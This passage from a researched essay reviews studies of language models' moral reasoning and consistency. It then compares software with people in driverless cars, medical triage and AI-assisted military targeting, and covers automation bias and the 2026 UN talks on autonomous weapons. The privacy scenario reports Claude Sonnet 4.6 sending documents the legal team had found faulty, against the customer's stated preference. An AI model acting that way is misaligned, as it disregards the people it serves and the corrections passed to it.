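Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argued that the test had underestimated the models. The models had written essays, so Zhu and Lazar gave them the philosophers' task of writing checklists. For 100 of the dilemmas, each model wrote its own checklist, and the automated marker measured how much of the human checklist it covered. The last column gives the same model's score for its ordinary answers.

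| Model | Share of human checklist covered by the model's checklist (%) | Score of open answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B (small) | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (small) | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (small) | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The three leading models can evidently identify more considerations in these dilemmas than they include in their essays. An engineer could make use of this by having a model write a checklist before it answers. This finding also weakens the claim that models miss important considerations because they can't identify them.

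But the small models did nearly as well, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that small models also know most of what matters, but the measure may instead be too easy. A long list that mentions honesty, harm, autonomy, fairness and the people affected will overlap with a philosopher's list for almost any dilemma. A tester could estimate how much of the 80-odd per cent is generic by marking a checklist that a model had written for a different case. If that checklist also covered 70%, the original scores would be little evidence that the model had understood the case it was given.

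Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' considerations, but when Shaw and colleagues tested a version of the same model, a few irrelevant sentences made it much less likely to choose the moral option in easy cases. A model can apparently list the right considerations without reliably acting on them. The checklists also can't test how a model weighs considerations against one another, since the two commanders who disagreed about bombing the bridge at noon could have written identical lists.

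Zhu and Lazar also counted the points each side had left out. Across 100 cases, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more extra points than the models, 917 to 878. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' extra points may not be substantive moral considerations. GPT-5.4 helped with the counting and its own lists did best, which is at least a reason to repeat the count with a different judge.

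The researchers also objected to how the philosophers had worded the items. The instructions told the philosophers to describe what most good answers would include, without assuming one line of argument, and to cover one point per item. Some items combined points, for instance by requiring that an option be both "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the items were not general enough and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. When the researchers marked the same answers again, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

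Some of the original items were probably too demanding. RIET Lab came to a similar conclusion about its own small benchmark, where follow-up experiments suggested that the output format and the framing of the task caused much of the low scoring by 12 leading models. But making an item more general nearly always makes it easier to satisfy. For example, if a checklist item changes from requiring a mention that the patient refused dialysis last year to requiring only a mention of the patient's wishes, a model that missed the refusal can now get the point. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the test is unlikely to help a hospital choose between them.

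Someone has already picked out the facts in these written dilemmas, as in Guarini's cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of this kind may not assess the skills that real use requires. According to Zhu and Lazar, the earlier study by Kilov and colleagues found that models reasoned at least as well as people under favourable conditions. Libert and colleagues cite the same study for its finding that models fail to pick out what is morally relevant when it is surrounded by irrelevant detail. These findings are compatible, and together they fit the rest of the evidence fairly well. A triage nurse has to find the relevant facts in a waiting room, and most of the work is noticing, for example, that a quiet old woman is confused.

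### Three targets

If a model really weighs moral considerations, it should be able to put wrongs in order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate this with an AI system that has to choose one of three military targets. Each attack would bring the same advantage, but the side effects differ:

- Attacking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die.
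- Attacking target B would destroy an ally's tank.
- Attacking target C would destroy an important religious site.

If the system judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C, a property called transitivity. If it judges C worse than A instead, its judgements form a circle, and no wrongness scores could fit all three, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

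If a system with a circle like this were used to choose targets, the order of its comparisons alone would decide what the army destroyed. Suppose it compares two targets, rejects the worse one, and compares the remaining one with the third. If it starts with A and B, it rejects A, then rejects B in favour of C, the religious site, and attacks C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up attacking A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends up attacking B.

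The experiment used short descriptions of everyday wrongs. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, and for each pair the model had to choose the worse one. The researchers tested five models at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices. They could read the probability each model gave to each answer, so they didn't have to repeat the questions.

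A set passed the weaker test if a single ranking agreed with the more probable answer to every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets passed. It passed the stricter test if the model also gave each of those answers a probability of at least 90%. Only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. The researchers also considered whether a model might switch between several rankings, as a person might in different moods, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

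Passing 36 out of 60 is much better than chance. With three options, someone who tossed a coin for each pair would avoid a circle three times in four. With seven options, there are 2,097,152 ways to answer the 21 questions, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so coin tosses would succeed about once in 416 attempts. The models' choices therefore had considerable structure, although most of it was weak.

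Some of that structure may have had nothing to do with morality. The researchers showed each pair of wrongs in both orders. In 26 of 30 comparisons, switching the order changed the model's ranking or how it failed to have one. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least serious in the other. If the pairs followed a fixed list, a model that always picked whichever wrong came first could pass the test perfectly, and its ranking would reverse when the order was switched.

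Averaging each model's answers over all its sets hid the problem. In Wasson and colleagues' averages, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A developer could therefore publish a sensible-looking table of a model's values that didn't describe how it answered in any one condition.

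The researchers had to switch off the models' reasoning because they could only read the probabilities of an immediate answer. They leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly, so the results apply most directly to a system that must answer immediately, and much less to one that can deliberate before recommending a strike. People's moral judgements also change with the order of presentation, and nobody has settled whether the effect is larger in models, but an earlier study found that people's moral choices were transitive once it allowed for some variation in their answers.

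Passing would not have proved competence either, since a process with no moral content can produce a ranking. Failing is more informative, but a particularist like Dancy might not accept that it shows a lack of judgement, because how bad a wrong is may depend on what it is compared with. This defence would be hard to extend to order effects, since nobody thinks listing a wrong first makes it worse.

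Models may still have moral concepts even though their rankings are unstable. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave 14 publicly available models descriptions of wrongs, many from the same collection that Wasson and colleagues used. For each of five kinds of moral concern, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished that concern from the others. These directions also helped to sort forum posts in agreement with human labels. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along one of these directions, its moral answers shifted in the expected way.

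Like the experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant", this is evidence that models do more than match wording. But changing a model's internal activity shows only that a concept can influence an answer, not that it has the right amount of influence when the activity is left alone. A model could represent both loyalty and physical harm well and still choose between them based on the order of two sentences.

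### One leak, five wordings

Libert and colleagues came closer to decisions with consequences by testing models as agents, which operate software tools instead of giving advice. They used three simulations. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, it must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it must decide whether to give a bank's customer details of a privacy policy or just a link to it. The researchers considered both options in each case defensible and tested only whether a model chose between them consistently.

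They wrote each scenario in five ways without changing any relevant fact or figure. They also varied the stakes across five levels, with the leak ranging from a contained spill to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They then tested each of nine models 100 times on every version.

Changing only the wording shifted how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. The largest shift was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which in one scenario almost always took an action under one wording and almost never under another. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. A company that tested only one wording could be badly wrong about what its agent would do.

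The models responded much more sensibly to the stakes. As the harm increased, their behaviour usually either stayed the same or moved steadily in one direction. Several were also very consistent about the chemical leak. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 on a combined measure of consistency in that case, but only 0.21 on the privacy policy. Good results in one setting therefore did not predict good results in another, so success at a different task would not justify approving a model for triage.

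Three scripted scenarios with one decision each are a small sample, and Libert and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the method, not as a ranking of models. A hospital could easily use the same method to test a triage system, by rewriting its patients' notes in five ways and checking whether the system ranked the patients in the same order each time. If the order changed a lot, the hospital would know that something was wrong.

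However, a consistent preference can cause mistakes. In the privacy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the customer the details under nearly every wording. The researchers then added to the scenario that the legal team had found errors in the documents and that the customer would rather read the policy online. Claude often gave the details anyway.

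## How do machines compare with people when lives depend on the decision?

A bank employee might also have sent the customer those faulty documents, and people make far worse mistakes when they are frightened, tired or angry. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whom Semler cites, defended autonomous weapons on these grounds. He thought robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this would be enough to save civilian lives.

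Arkin gave several reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure whether someone is armed, even at the risk of being destroyed. It can carry better sensors than human eyes, and it feels no rage when a comrade dies. It might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. Arkin's example was the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing.

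Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq as evidence about anger. About one in ten said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a civilian or damaged property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect.

Tiredness also impairs people's performance. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment*, found that people who had been awake for 24 hours did about as badly on a coordination task as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.10%, which is above the legal driving limit in the United States. In a trial by Landrigan and colleagues (2004), junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors when their schedule included shifts of at least 24 hours than when it had only shorter ones.

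Removing emotion and exhaustion would still leave other causes of error. In August 2021, American drone operators followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, mistook its driver for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigation put much of the blame on confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. A neural network could make the same mistake if it had learned to associate white cars with bombers.

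Human Rights Watch has objected that emotions also restrain soldiers, since compassion may stop them from firing on a crowd. Arkin opposed a ban but supported a moratorium until robots could do at least as well as soldiers. Whether robots can do that is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is much better for cars than for weapons.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, publishes the largest record of driverless travel in the United States. It counts 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rate was 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. The company counts these crashes regardless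 of who was at fault.

The table compares the number of injury crashes involving Waymo's cars with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
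| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, perhaps because even a careful car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include every company that reports crashes to the federal government. Its results are consistent with this pattern.

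Waymo stands to gain from these results, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It assumes that the police never hear of 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human rate to allow for them, which favours its cars. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using federal reports on automated vehicles and state records of human crashes. The federal rules required companies to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, so the researchers had to estimate which of 736 crashes the police would probably have heard about if a person had been driving, and only 22% qualified.

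Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports city results ranging from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

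IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years, and the IIHS figure includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. Such choices can greatly change the size of the advantage, though both analyses find one overall.

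Some critics think that Waymo's new cars do better than the average car mainly because they have automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answered this with a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models with modern safety features, according to a summary of the study in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

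The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is therefore the right standard for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces ordinary traffic, but a low one for judging whether its cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If impaired and inattentive drivers caused half of all injury crashes while driving very few of the miles, the rate for everyone else would be about 1.9 per million miles, still nearly three times Waymo's.

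These comparisons cover few of the roads and conditions that drivers face. The human figures exclude motorways, the cities get little snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance. The cars have also driven too few miles to establish a death rate. Their total is just under the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even if nobody died. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco killed someone by crashing into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo.

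Driverless cars may save many lives overall and still do worse than people in certain rare cases. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet, when most people would have known not to move the car.

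Regulators might not quickly notice if the safety record got worse as fleets grew. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteered its mileage figures. In its report, IIHS warns that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026).

### Emergencies that chatbots miss

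Machines might do better than triage nurses, as they might do better than human drivers. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses gave 3.3% of all patients too low a priority and 28.9% too high. They recognised only about 66% of the patients who turned out to be severely ill. The researchers judged the priorities afterwards from electronic records, which contained some information the nurses did not have.

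Language models have done well when medical staff supplied the facts. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the written records of nearly 80 emergency patients in Boston. From the triage notes alone, it gave the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two-thirds of the patients. Two experienced doctors who read the same records did so for about half. This is impressive, but diagnosing patients from notes is a different task from deciding who can wait, and a nurse had already examined the patients and written down what seemed important.

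Patients who consult a chatbot at home have to decide which facts to give it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was probably wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some people could consult one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and the right course of action in 56%. People who consulted the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 45%, which was no better than people without a model.

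Many users left out important symptoms, and some ignored good advice. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent product in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's sex and whether a friend played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but 52% of its responses to emergencies were not urgent enough. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised seeing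 a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, a friend's reassurance made ChatGPT Health much more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care.

ChatGPT Health wasn't necessarily worse than the Californian nurses, who missed about 34% of severely ill patients, because its written cases deliberately included difficult ones and the nurses could see their patients. Average accuracy would hide missed emergencies, as it did with the rare surrendering soldiers. If 5% of the people who ask for advice have an emergency, a system that misses half of them can still be 97.5% accurate.

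The best field evidence so far comes from software that advises clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the model. Patients' reported recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study. The clinicians examined the patients and made the final decisions, so the study does not show that the model could replace them.

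### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Most public evidence about AI-assisted targeting comes from journalists. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said a check of several hundred names had found about 90% correct. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

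Even if the 90% figure is right, it is hard to interpret. It would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, but it doesn't show how many of them died. The officers who checked the sample presumably compared it with other intelligence, which could also be wrong. Some errors also depended on how membership of Hamas was defined. The officers said that the software sometimes marked police and civil defence workers who communicated in similar patterns to militants, and one wondered how close to Hamas a person had to be to count as a member.

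Use of such software has since spread. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a report in The Guardian, Israel and the United States have used AI-based targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of that war. These are also press accounts, and the number of strikes doesn't show how many hit the wrong people.

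In all these cases people reportedly approved the attacks. Semafor mentions reports that AI-powered drones killed Russian soldiers as early as 2024, but experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people. Both could be true, because a drone may steer itself for the last few hundred metres towards a target that its operator chose.

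A sound comparison between software and officers would need similar attacks, the same rules, and independent investigators to establish who died. No such comparison is available for Gaza. The officers told Abraham that early in the war the army also began to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so a rise in civilian deaths could have come from that rule, the software, or both.

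Nobody knows the human error rate either. In the air war against Islamic State, the American-led coalition acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated at least 8,000. Whether a machine looks safer than the pilots could depend on which count is used.

Even a fair comparison of error rates could mislead, because software can increase the number of attacks. Suppose officers working alone find 100 targets and 5% are mistakes, while a system finds 1,000 and 3% are mistakes. The system puts 30 wrong people on the list instead of five. Many of the additional strikes would not have happened without the software, whereas a driverless taxi mostly replaces a journey that someone would have made anyway.

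### Feedback and opponents

Engineers get excellent feedback on how machines drive. Sensors record a crash as it happens, and similar situations recur at thousands of junctions, so a company can correct a fault and see whether it returns. But if a hospital sends home a seriously ill patient who then goes to another hospital, the first may never learn how ill he was, and an army seldom gets reliable information about whom it has killed.

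Other road users also mostly try to avoid a collision, though protesters in San Francisco found in 2023 that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. An enemy in war would look much harder for such tricks. Patients rarely try to deceive a triage system, though they may exaggerate their symptoms to be seen sooner or play them down out of embarrassment.

The three settings also differ in how much the decision depends on values as well as facts. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should avoid hitting a cyclist. Whether a patient is having a heart attack is a factual question, but which of two patients should get the last intensive-care bed is partly a question of value. In the account of Lavender, identifying a militant was a factual task, at least once someone had defined membership, but accepting 15 civilian deaths to kill him was a moral decision made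 by people.

Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that software can outperform people when the goal is clear and feedback is plentiful. It also supports Arkin's general point that machines need not be perfect to save lives. But it is weak evidence about targeting, which lacks almost all the conditions that made success in driving possible.

### Twenty seconds to approve

Armies often respond to worries about targeting software by promising that a person will approve each strike. This helps only if the person would notice a mistake. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 80 of the wrong ones still approves 20, while one who trusts the software and rejects only 20 approves 80. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice despite evidence against it, can turn the first kind of reviewer into the second.

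*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment with students in a simulated cockpit. All of them had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When the computer failed to give an alert, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the computer's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

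Wrong suggestions from a machine can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 46% among very experienced ones.

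*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a decision closer to the one a drone operator makes. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed with them, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were civilians in a simulation, and trained operators might resist better. But the researchers had shown participants pictures of people harmed by drone strikes and asked them to treat the choices as real, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation.

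The evidence is mixed on whether haste makes people defer more to machines, though it seems likely. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Even under pressure, these experts had already made their own estimates, whereas an officer who sees the software's answer first has no estimate to compare it with.

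The pace some armies want would leave people little time to make an independent estimate. According to Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, with about 20 people doing work that had once taken some 2,000. If those 20 shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. Someone could check a map reference in that time but could hardly investigate whether a man was a fighter.

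In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries mistook two allied aircraft for enemy missiles and killed three airmen. A Defense Science Board review found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The operators had only moments to intervene and little reason to think the machine was wrong.

Supervision can also fail because people stop paying attention when nothing goes wrong for a long time. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, partly because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside marked crossings. The person at the wheel, whose job was to take over in such cases, was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The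 anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called this role a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Requiring a person's approval may therefore close the responsibility gap formally but treat that person unfairly.

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women tested a better arrangement. Software sorted the X-rays by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this found 29% more cancers than having two radiologists read every X-ray, with 44% less reading and almost no increase in false alarms. The radiologists had time to look, knew how to interpret the images, and could confirm a suspected cancer with a biopsy. An officer who has 20 seconds and no way to confirm a target has none of these advantages.

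Human approval partly addresses the objection about dignity, because someone could consider whether a particular man has to die. But the reviewer has to consider the man himself, not just confirm that he is male. A useful rule would therefore have to require a review and specify what the reviewer must know and how long the review should take.

### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have been arguing over such a rule. According to ThePrint, one draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that select and attack targets. In September, American and Russian delegates got negotiators to drop a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

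The dispute continued when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The convention restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and all 128 parties must agree before they can adopt anything. Moise (2026) reported in *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva* that the chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to move faster.

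The UN conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on "killer robots" and recommend whether it should be binding. The text uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations refused to accept that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules.

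The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, bans those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Anews reports that the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The first ban addresses unreliability, so it would no longer cover a weapon that became predictable enough. The second would apply even to accurate weapons, which fits the Red Cross's view that people must never hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

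The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. In a working paper summarised in Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, it argued that existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. It also argued that governments could agree on non-binding guidelines sooner and update them faster as technology changed, whereas a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, can make weapons less dangerous to civilians.

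This last claim is close to Arkin's, and it may well be true of some functions. A missile that can abort when a bus comes into view is better than one that can't. But such functions don't show that a weapon that chooses its own human targets would be safer than a soldier, and nobody has the data to compare the two. The American argument also largely fails to address the Red Cross's second ban.

Russia shares the American view that existing law is sufficient. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the states that considered the demands for new restrictions premature and excessive. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by insisting that observers speak only at the end. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had stalled deliberately, while the Americans had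 looked for wording that everyone could accept.

The experts may still recommend a binding protocol by 2028, but any of the 128 parties could block it. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They could agree on stronger rules without Russian or American consent, but those rules would bind only the states that joined.
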